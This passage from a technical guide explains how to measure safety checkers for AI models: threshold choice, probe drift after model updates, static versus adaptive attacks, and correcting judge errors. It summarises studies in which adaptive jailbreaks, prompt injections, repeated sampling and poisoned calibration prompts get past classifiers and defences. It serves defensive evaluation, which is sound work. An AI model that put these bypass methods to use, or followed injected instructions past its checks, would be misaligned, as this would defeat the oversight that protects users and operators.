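| 88.67% (SC-Pro's clean rate) | 29% | 60 points |
| 80% | 18% | 62 points |

The built-in checker starts at a very lenient setting, where accepting a few more false alarms on clean prompts would stop many more attacks. J roughly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, even though the checker has become no better at distinguishing clean prompts from attacks.

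d′ has a practical weakness of its own. If a checker blocks every harmful input in the test, z(1) is infinite and the tester can't calculate d′ without adjusting the counts.

### How much of SC-Pro's gain came from the threshold

With SC-Pro, the attacked bypass rate fell from 67% to 19%. According to the model, tightening the built-in checker until it matched SC-Pro's clean rate would have lowered the attacked rate to about 29% with no new defence. By this estimate, the stricter threshold accounts for about 38 points of the improvement and SC-Pro's better separation for about 10.

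The same calculation works for the other two checkers that Park and colleagues combined with SC-Pro. All figures are for the SneakyPrompt set on Stable Diffusion, with SC-Pro shifting the embedding in random directions. Each pair gives the clean rate, then the attacked rate.

| Checker | Alone | With SC-Pro | Estimated attacked rate if the checker alone matched SC-Pro's clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
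| Built-in | 98.67% / 67.33% | 88.67% / 18.67% | 29% |
| MHSC | 98.83% / 63.00% | 97.50% / 38.67% | 51% |
| Q16 | 91.50% / 72.67% | 86.00% / 53.17% | 62% |

The measured drops are very uneven, at 49, 24 and 20 points. After the adjustment for the threshold, SC-Pro's share is 10, 12 and 9 points. SC-Pro may help all three checkers about equally and look best with the built-in one mostly because it gave up the most clean prompts there. (By d′, the version with MHSC comes out ahead of the version with the built-in checker, the reverse of the order by J.)

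SC-Pro's other variant, which shifts the embedding around a circle, does worse on this calculation. With the built-in checker, it passed 91.00% of clean prompts and 33.50% of attacked ones. This gives a d′ of 1.77, the same as the built-in checker alone. If the model's assumptions hold, a stricter threshold on the built-in checker would have produced the same pass rates without generating 15 extra pictures.

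These estimates are illustrative and sensitive to small changes in the counts. The built-in checker's false positive rate of 1.33% represents 8 blocks in 600 runs. With 4 blocks, the estimate of 29% would have been 21%, and with 12 it would have been 35%. SC-Pro's share of the gain could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 16 points, even if the model is right.

The model may also be wrong about attacked prompts. Park and colleagues say these attacks target the built-in checker with full knowledge of how it works. An attacker can stop searching for a prompt as soon as a picture passes, which would leave many scores bunched just on the passing side of the threshold. Slightly tightening the threshold would then catch far more of them than a normal distribution predicts. SC-Pro's premise also suggests this bunching, since pictures that the checker catches after a small shift probably scored close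 to the threshold before it. In that case, the re-tuned checker could do better than 29%, and possibly as well as SC-Pro.

Attacked prompts that produce blurred or innocent pictures have the opposite effect. They will score much like clean prompts, so no threshold can catch them without blocking clean prompts as well. If the set contains many of them, the true figure would be above 29%.

Even harmless scores may not follow a normal distribution in the upper tail, which matters for setting the threshold. Shire and Kim found that in eight of nine cases, the highest 1% of harmless scores began at a higher score than it would under a normal distribution. Their checkers examine text, so the size of the effect may differ for pictures.

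Park and colleagues could avoid all these assumptions by tightening the built-in checker's similarity limits until it passes 88.67% of clean prompts, then running it on the same 200 attacked prompts. They would need no new pictures if they kept the originals, because the test depends only on the scores. SC-Pro keeps a modest advantage if about 29% of the attacked prompts get through, but its advantage on this set disappears if the figure is close to 19%. The estimates for MHSC and Q16 are somewhat better evidence that SC-Pro adds something, because the attacks weren't made against those checkers, so the scores are less likely to cluster at their thresholds.

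### Tied and saturated scores

A threshold can give a 1% false positive rate only if it separates the highest-scoring 1% of harmless inputs from the rest. If some inputs have tied scores, there may be no such threshold.

Li and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier that looks for hidden instructions. It scored most of the attacked inputs so low (the median was 0.002) that the usual threshold of 0.5 would have caught none of them. They therefore set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on clean cases, intending to flag 1% of them. But many clean cases had the same score, and the actual false positive rate was 4% for the smaller version of the classifier and 5% for the larger. At those rates, the smaller version detected 11% of the attacks and the larger detected 64%.

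Shire and Kim's rule prevents overshoot by setting the threshold at the lowest score at which the checker flags no more than 1% of harmless inputs. But if 5% of harmless inputs share the top score, the rule puts the threshold above that score. The false positive rate is then zero, and the checker also misses every harmful input with that score. No threshold would give a rate of 1%, so the tester should report the rate obtained and re-tune the other checkers to match it.

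Saturated scores are an extreme case of ties, in which nearly every input scores either 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of verdict scores were at one of these extremes for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a checker that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, the checker kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

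Suppose, for example, that a checker gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful inputs and 8% of harmless ones, and 0 to everything else. It can run at a false positive rate of 8%, or it can block nothing. The only way to reach 1% is to block a random one in eight of the inputs that score 1, which lowers the detection rate from 80% to 10%. The checker may work well at 8%, but it gives every input it flags the same score, so it can't pick out the worst of them.

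Na tested one reasoning checker and also developed a rival, ResponseGuard, which gives a graded score without writing out its reasoning. Na reports that ResponseGuard's scores match its accuracy well, but gives no detection rate for it at the same 1% limit, so the size of its advantage there is unknown. A checker with graded scores can also still be set at a poor threshold. When ResponseGuard checked answers sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

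### Thresholds that drift after an update

A threshold that was right when it was tested can become wrong after a software update. Shire and Kim studied this problem in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. A probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, but replacing the model changes those activations.

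The study trained each probe on one version of a public model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the probe and threshold. It then swapped in a later version of the model and ran the same test prompts through it. The study covered 16 model updates, two of which were tested on two data sets, for 18 cases in all. In ten cases the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half.

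The two most extreme cases both involved Mistral-7B, an open model, and went in opposite directions:

| Update | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-tuned version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Instruction-tuned version 0.1 to 0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

After the second update, the share of harmful prompts that got past the probe rose from 26% to 64%. An operator who tracked only complaints about blocked requests would have thought the probe had improved.

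AUROC barely moved in either case. It measures whether harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. An update that raises every score equally doesn't change that order, but it pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold. Shire and Kim applied a published AUROC-based test for outdated probes, and it flagged none of the 18 cases.

Youden's J would have been misleading too. In the first Mistral case, J rose from 39 to 64 points, which would look like an improvement in the probe, but d′ fell from about 2.06 to 1.84. The update had mostly moved the probe to a stricter operating point that nobody had chosen.

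The study is less clear about how common such drift is. Eight of the ten large increases came from its first phase, in which most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Shire and Kim chose those updates without a rule fixed in advance. They did fix a rule for the second phase, and three of its nine cases drifted. The phases also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in drift. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and detection collapsed in only one case.

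The operator can correct this by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, running them through the updated model, and setting the threshold again from the new scores. This takes little work and needs no new labels. In the nine first-phase cases, it brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, for a target of 1%. It doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. In the first Mistral case, the detection rate ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.

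The stored prompts need protection. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of a set of 1,000 with selected harmful prompts, the reset probes detected less than 2% of harmful prompts.

A separate checker has its own weights, so updating the model doesn't change the checker's scores for a given input. But if the checker examines the model's output, its bypass rate can still change. Park and colleagues found that Q16 blocked 8.50% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from clean prompts, but only 2.33% of those from Safe Latent Diffusion, a generator designed to avoid inappropriate content. The built-in checker's block rate hardly changed, at 1.33% and 1.67%. An operator who replaces the generator therefore has to measure the clean bypass rate again, even if the checker stays the same.

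## Choosing how strong an attack to test

An attacked bypass rate depends on the attack as well as the checker. For instance, SC-Pro let through about 18% of attacked prompts that predated it, but about 60% of prompts that Park and colleagues optimised against it.

The bypass rate measured with one attack is only a minimum for what a stronger attacker could achieve. If 60% of attacked inputs pass, a stronger attacker could get at least 60% through by reusing the same inputs. If only 2% pass, the rate alone doesn't show whether the checker is strong or the attack is weak.

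### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed set of attacked inputs made without reference to the checker under test. It takes little compute to run, is easy to repeat after every software update, and shows whether a checker catches attacks that are already public. But public attacks can end up in a checker's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten checkers on 1,445 prompts and compared their accuracy on public benchmark prompts and new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

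The study suggests that some checkers were trained on the public prompts, though the new prompts may also have been harder. A small drop doesn't prove that a checker can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a checker that blocks nearly everything would do well on any set of attacks.

A transferred attack reuses inputs made against a different checker. The attacks in SC-Pro's main results target Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, and Park and colleagues reuse them on two other checkers, Q16 and MHSC, and on two other image generators. A high bypass rate from a transferred attack is worrying because it means an attacker can bypass the checker with inputs made without access to it. A low rate may only mean that the two checkers differ. This possibility also makes transferred attacks an unfair basis for ranking the two.

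Attacks tend to transfer best between related systems. Park and colleagues took prompts that worked against two image generators and tried them on one-step models trained to imitate those generators. About 72% of the prompts still worked in one case and 80% in the other.

An adaptive attack uses inputs designed or optimised against the checker under test. It comes closest to what a determined attacker would do, but it is slow, takes skill, and can fail for reasons unrelated to the checker.

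### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers learned to distrust weak attacks while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain how to test defences against such inputs. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They consider tests that ignore the defence "of very limited utility". Running a well-known attack with its default settings isn't enough either, because its developers tuned those settings against older defences.

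An attacker searches for failures instead of picking inputs at random. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may find one quickly.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

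Developers often made the mistake of reusing an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. The label "adaptive" is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more useful to know what the testers changed to suit the defence and why they expected the change to work.

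The failure of all thirteen defences shows that peer review and an adaptive test together were not enough to catch the problem. The result isn't an estimate of the share of defences that fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas.

### What recent re-evaluations found

Work on language models went through the same cycle. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (in which the user tries to get forbidden material) and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

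| Defence | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags any action that still occurs | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Above 95% for both |
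| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |

On a benchmark's static attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

The four classifiers in the top two rows are checkers in the ordinary sense. An attack on one of them succeeds only if the hidden instruction gets past the checker and the model then carries it out, so the checker passed a working input for at least the share of the attacker's goals given by the success rate. Many of these inputs looked like routine office messages. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the classifiers couldn't have caught them without blocking many more harmless inputs, so a stricter threshold would also raise the false positive rate.

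The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They also gave the attacker a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An operator who mainly faces casual misuse therefore learns less from a figure like 90% than one who faces skilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are still worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

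Other recent work shows the same general pattern. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a separate test of Circuit Breakers by Schwinn and Geisler, who also reached 100% and needed only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack alters the model's internal representation of the input, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that adaptive attacks keep exposing weaknesses in every family of defence it covers. It does not rank the defences, because the studies gave attackers different access and budgets.

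A strong attack doesn't guarantee a fair test, however. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what text a defence receives during scoring. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the defence had a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot. A stronger attack would not have revealed this. A tester should confirm that the checker receives exactly what it would in deployment.

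### SC-Pro under an adaptive attack

Park and colleagues report their adaptive tests in an appendix. Because SC-Pro's shifts are random, they used a standard method that looks for inputs that work on average across the random changes. They ran it against both variants of SC-Pro, the one with shifts in random directions ("spherical") and the one with shifts around a circle ("circular"). These are the bypass rates for text-to-image prompts, with the built-in checker throughout:

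| Prompts optimised against | No SC-Pro | Spherical SC-Pro | Circular SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variant (original SneakyPrompt set) | 67.33% | 18.33% | 22.50% |
| Spherical SC-Pro | 93.14% | 59.80% | 53.90% |
| Circular SC-Pro | 85.00% | 38.30% | 51.67% |

The spherical variant's bypass rate more than triples, from 18.33% to 59.80%, when the attack targets it. The circular variant's rate rises from 22.50% to 53.90% in its worst case. The spherical variant therefore does better than the circular one on the original prompts but worse under the strongest attack on each.

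The reversal is weak evidence that circular SC-Pro is more robust, because the gap in the middle row is six prompts, which could easily be chance. The percentages in that row match a sample of about 102 prompts, not the 200 in the main experiment, and those in the bottom row match about 60.

Circular SC-Pro's worst result comes from prompts aimed at the spherical variant, which is also odd, because an attack made for a particular defence should do at least as well as one made for another. The difference is only about two points, but it suggests that the attack on circular SC-Pro could have been stronger, so 53.90% may be too low.

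The starting figure for circular SC-Pro also differs between the appendix (22.50%) and the main table (33.50%), and the paper doesn't explain why. The reversal holds with either figure, but the attack added about 31 points if the starting figure is 22.50% and about 20 if it is 33.50%.

Park and colleagues conclude that SC-Pro "still performs effectively", and the results without SC-Pro partly support this. The prompts optimised against spherical SC-Pro were also stronger against the built-in checker alone, and 93.14% of them got past it. SC-Pro cut that rate by a third, but it had cut the rate for the original prompts by nearly three quarters.

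Some of that remaining benefit probably comes from a stricter operating point. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier for SC-Pro's main results, tightening the built-in checker until it passed 88.67% of clean prompts would lower its bypass rate under attack from 93% to about 68%. SC-Pro's rate of 60% is about 9 points better, close to its estimated advantage on the original prompts. This estimate is rough because the appendix gives no clean bypass rate for these tests, so the calculation uses the one from the main experiment.

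Park and colleagues also point out that the attack is slow, taking seven days on a V100 graphics processor to find 200 prompts, or about 50 minutes each. That delay would hardly matter to somebody who wants one forbidden picture, though it would to somebody trying to produce them in bulk. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day's use of ordinary hardware.

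### Recognising a failed attack

The appendix's results for image editing look much better for SC-Pro. Each test used 61 inputs, so the percentages convert exactly to counts:

| Inputs optimised against | No SC-Pro | Spherical SC-Pro | Circular SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variant (original MMA-Diffusion set) | 80.33% (49) | 24.59% (15) | 8.20% (5) |
| Spherical SC-Pro | 6.56% (4) | 1.64% (1) | 1.64% (1) |
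| Circular SC-Pro | 40.98% (25) | 13.11% (8) | 13.11% (8) |

The optimisation meant to strengthen the attack made it much weaker. With SC-Pro switched off, the bypass rate fell from 80.33% to 6.56%, and only four inputs got past the built-in checker. That left SC-Pro almost nothing to stop, so the fall in the spherical variant's bypass rate from 24.59% to 1.64% is not evidence that SC-Pro is robust. An attacker would have kept the original inputs, so 24.59% is the better estimate of the spherical variant's weakness.

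Park and colleagues say that SC-Pro holds up well, then acknowledge that the attack's success rates dropped sharply and that they had trouble getting it to converge. They present this as if it were further evidence for the defence, but it could equally mean that the attack needed more work.

The bottom row may show a real weakness in SC-Pro. Park and colleagues found no image-editing attack that the built-in checker caught and SC-Pro missed. If that is also true here, circular SC-Pro passed 8 of the 25 attacked inputs that got past the built-in checker (about a third), compared with 5 of 49 for the original inputs (about a tenth). Even a badly degraded attack seems to have made the inputs that still got past the built-in checker harder for SC-Pro to catch, though the counts are too small to be sure.

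Carlini and colleagues recommend a series of checks for catching failed attacks. Several of them carry over to checkers:

| Check | What happens if the attack works properly |
|---|---|
| Switch the defence off | The bypass rate is high |
| Compare with a simpler or borrowed attack | The adaptive attack does at least as well |
| Double the number of search steps | The bypass rate hardly changes |
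| Hold the defence's randomness fixed | The attack succeeds more easily |
| Try many random alterations | They succeed less often than the attack |
| Run the attack on a defence that others have already broken | It succeeds there too |

The image-editing attack fails the first two checks. Doubling the search steps is probably the most useful check for such a slow attack, because a bypass rate that is still climbing when the tester stops depends more on the stopping point than on the checker. None of these checks proves that an attack is strong, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could satisfy their whole list.

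They also advise combining attacks input by input, so that a request counts as a bypass if any attack gets it past the checker, since an attacker needs only one method that works. The combined rate is at least as high as the best single attack's rate, and it can be much higher if the attacks succeed on different requests.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try more than once. Suppose each try has the same chance p of getting through, and the tries are independent. One try fails with chance 1 − p, so K tries all fail with chance (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

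chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one bypass is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. Under these assumptions, almost anyone willing to try 392 times would get past a checker that passes only 1% of attacked inputs.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to get a language model, Llama 2 13B Chat, to answer harmful requests. Varying the settings that control how the model picks its words succeeded on 89% of requests, while adding an optimised string of text to the request succeeded on 31%. But the first method got 392 answers per request (8 from each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second got only one.

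The comparison can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given the second method 392 tries, using the different strings it produced along the way.

They then measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. These results aren't strictly comparable with the 83% because the judges differed. The 160 requests also come from the set in which Chouldechova and colleagues found many harmless prompts, so some of the successes were probably acceptable answers. Still, anybody who reports a best-of-50 rate for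 a new attack should first show that it beats 50 plain repeats.

These experiments measured a model's own refusals, without a separate checker. The same arithmetic applies to a checker, but the assumptions behind it often fail, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction.

Some checkers always give the same decision on the same input. Submitting an input to one of these 392 times gives the attacker no better chance than submitting it once. Small changes to the wording may not help much either if the checker reacts to something that all the versions share.

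The chance of success also varies between requests. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is 1%, and the formula gives a success rate of 98% after 392 tries. The true figure is 50%, because the second half never succeeds. Putting an average into the formula overstates the result whenever the chances are unequal. The Llama 2 7B figures fit this pattern. An earlier study had reported a one-try success rate of 31% for that model on the same requests. If every request had that chance, 50 tries would almost always succeed, but the measured rate was 83%.

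An attacker who learns from each response is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because later tries have a higher chance of working than earlier ones. An operator who suspends accounts after a few blocked requests lowers the attacker's chance of success.

SC-Pro shows how much this uncertainty can matter. Its spherical variant let through an average of 18.67% of the original attacked prompts per try, with fresh randomness each time. If every prompt had the same 18.67% chance, 87% of them would get through at least once in ten tries. If some prompts always got through and the rest never did, the figure would stay at about 19%. Park and colleagues ran every prompt three times, so they could narrow this range by reporting how many of the 200 got through at least once.

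The SC-Pro paper argues that the defence's randomness makes it hard for attackers to defeat it through repeated queries. That is plausible for an attacker who is trying to learn from the responses, since random decisions are harder to interpret. But the randomness also means that a prompt blocked once may pass on the next try.

Repetition also complicates comparisons between people and automated attacks. On a subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human attackers 100%. The human figure comes from a competition with over 500 participants, where a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. It therefore shows that the defences could be broken, but not that a typical person would beat the search.

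### What to fix and state before testing

Testers should set the terms of the attack before they see any results, and use the same terms for every checker they compare. The most important term is what the attacker knows. MELON's bypass figures in the table above differ by 19 points depending on whether the attacker knew its design. It is safest to assume the attacker has full knowledge, with narrow exceptions. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the operator can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. SC-Pro's random shifts meet this standard because the system draws new ones for each request. A secret list of blocked words probably wouldn't, since an attacker could discover it one word at a time.

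The report should be equally precise about the attacker's feedback, which may include the checker's score, only its decision, or only the final answer. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the four classifiers, their search received both the confidence score and the decision. Many real services reveal less, so an operator might reasonably test with decisions alone. The report should say so, because the result won't apply if the scores leak or if the attacker can download the same checker and practise on it.

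An evaluation should also state its limits on queries and time, and the hardware used. Publishing the bypass rate at several query limits, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 per request, lets readers see whether the rate has levelled off and pick the limit that matches the attackers they expect.

The stopping rule determines when the attacker gives up or declares success. If the checker is randomized and the search stops at the first pass, that pass may have been luck. The tester should rerun the final input several times with fresh randomness and report the pass rate on those reruns separately from the share of requests that passed at least once during the search.

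Even with all this fixed, one test can produce two very different bypass rates. Suppose attackers know a checker's design but see only its decisions. They have up to 500 queries for each of 200 harmful requests and stop at the first pass. They succeed on 46 requests after an average of 200 queries each, and use all 500 on each of the other 154. They therefore succeed on 23% of the requests, while the checker passes 46 of 86,200 inputs, or about 0.05%. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only the second would make the checker look almost unbeatable.

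## Counting bypasses and stating the uncertainty

Two testers can run the same attack on the same checker and report very different bypass rates if they divide by different totals or count different events as successes. Even when they agree on both, a rate measured on a few hundred inputs is an estimate, and the report should state how far off it could be.

### Which inputs to divide by

A tester can divide the number of bypasses by all attacked inputs, by those still harmful after the attack, or by the inputs that the checker blocked before the attack. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Two checkers receive the same 100 harmful inputs, first unaltered and then attacked, and every input stays harmful.

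| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked when unaltered | 30 | 90 |
| Blocked when unaltered, passed under attack | 3 | 27 |
| Attack success rate on blocked inputs | 3/30 = 10% | 27/90 = 30% |
| Total bypass rate under attack | 73/100 = 73% | 37/100 = 37% |

Checker A lets through about twice as many attacked inputs as checker B, even though its attack success rate makes it look three times as robust. Checker A blocked few harmful inputs before the attack, so there were few blocked inputs that the attack could get through.

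A developer can use the 10% and 30% rates to see how often the alteration reverses a correct block, while an operator can use the 73% and 37% rates to see how much attacked material gets through. If the alteration had made some inputs harmless, the tester would have to remove them from the total to find how often each checker fails on material it should block.

The total bypass rate follows from the other figures:

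total bypass rate = m + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of harmful inputs that the checker misses without an attack, and s is the attack success rate on the rest. For checker A, this gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73. The formula assumes that inputs the checker missed before the attack stay missed, which isn't always true. Li and colleagues found that one attack raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate for hidden instructions from 66% to 100%. The attack success rate would be 0% in that case and wouldn't reflect the improvement. If an attack on checker A also made it catch 20 of the 70 inputs it had missed, the total bypass rate would be 53%.

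Li and colleagues report attack success only on inputs that each checker had flagged before the attack. Their highest figure is 62%, for Llama Guard 3 on phishing emails. But Llama Guard 3 had flagged only 52 of the 100 emails, so the attack got about 32 more past it. If it still missed the other 48 after they were attacked, about 80% of the attacked emails got through. To avoid relying on this assumption, testers should attack every harmful input, including those that already pass, and publish the counts before and after.

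### Checking that a counted success was real

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and databases. The benchmark's software was supposed to place 43 hidden instructions in material the agent reads. It failed to place 39 of them but still counted all 43 as attacks.

Undelivered attacks should lower the success rate, since they can't work. But the software also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required the same tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs and counted a success only when the agent used the tool as the attacker intended. The success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (3 runs). These figures come from one benchmark, so errors elsewhere may be much smaller.

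Switching the defence off can expose counting errors as well as failed attacks. With no defence running, the benchmark still reported false rejections because it counted ordinary failures, such as a missing file, as blocks.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

To find out how many bypasses were harmful, somebody has to judge what got through. Testers often give this job to a language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect on the average result:

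measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true rate is α. TPR and FPR describe the judge, not the checker. TPR is the share of harmful results that the judge marks as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless results that it marks as harmful.

In one of their examples, attacks succeed equally often against two systems (α = 0.5) and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, so the systems appear to differ by 14 points when they are equally safe. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this error, because it is the same for both systems.

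Solving the formula for α gives the correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is then 0.5 for both systems, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for the second. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction matters most when bypasses are rare, as they should be with a good checker. If 2% of attacks succeed and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the measured bypass rate will be about 11.6%, and most of the counted bypasses will be false alarms.

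A judge usually examines only the inputs that passed, because a blocked attack has already failed. The tester should then correct the share of passes that the judge marks as harmful, and multiply the result by the share of inputs that passed. Suppose 80 of 200 attacked inputs pass, and a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 marks half of those 80 as harmful. The corrected share is one third, so about 13% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 20% before correction.

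### Uncertainty about the judge

Testers have to estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's decisions with human labels on a sample of results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from this sample in the final interval. Without their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[p(1 − p)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

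Here p is the measured rate on n judged results, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless results with human labels.

If the uncorrected rate of 0.60 above came from 200 judged results, the usual interval around it would be 0.53 to 0.67, which doesn't contain the true rate of 0.50. With human labels for 50 harmful and 50 harmless results, the corrected estimate would be 0.50, with an interval of about 0.33 to 0.67. Judging more results with the same model would narrow the corrected interval only slightly, because more than half of the variance comes from the 100 human labels. When the true rate is low, the (1 − α)² term dominates, so labels on harmless results are the most useful.

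An operator may only need to know whether the true rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into one on the measured rate. For a true limit of 5%, and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the converted limit is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%. The method then subtracts a margin for chance variation in both the judged results and the human labels. With 10,000 judged results and 200 human labels of each kind, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points, so the measured rate must be below 10.6%.

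That test is very hard to pass. A checker with no harmful bypasses would have a measured rate of about 10%, because of the judge's false alarms. A checker would need a true rate of about 0.8%, far below the 5% limit, to have an even chance of passing. A judge with fewer false alarms, or more human labels on harmless results, would help much more than another 10,000 judged results.

The correction can also make a comparison worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One LLM judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers (TPR − FPR was 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09). In that judge's raw scores, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened this deficit to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49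 points.

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so any error in the numerator grows as that gap shrinks. A gap of 0.6 multiplies errors by 1.7, and a gap of 0.1 by 10. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ instead starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to the extent that they are informative. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, three times the true difference.

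The same problem could easily arise with checkers. A strict checker lets through mainly subtle material, and a judge probably makes more mistakes on that than on the blatant material that gets past a lenient checker. The safest approach is therefore to measure the judge's error rates separately for each checker and each attack. If TPR − FPR is small, the remedy is a better judge or more human labels, because no formula can recover information missing from the judge's decisions.

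### How judges perform on attacked material

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automatic judges against human labels on the outputs of attacked language models. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and sent them to four open models using five methods. The methods ranged from asking directly to trying up to 10,000 random variations of a request. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored every output, and people labelled 6,642 of the outputs it had flagged as harmful.

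The labellers scored outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was only slightly better than that (the paper gives 57% in one place and 53% in another). Changing the threshold would not have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's outputs, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because nearly all of them were wrong on some requests.

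Judges may still do better than chance across everything an attack produces, because these results exclude the outputs that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including most of the plain refusals. The remaining outputs either had fooled at least one judge or were truly harmful, and they were probably much harder to classify. The labellers also counted partial compliance with warnings as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work, so some disagreements may reflect different definitions of harm.

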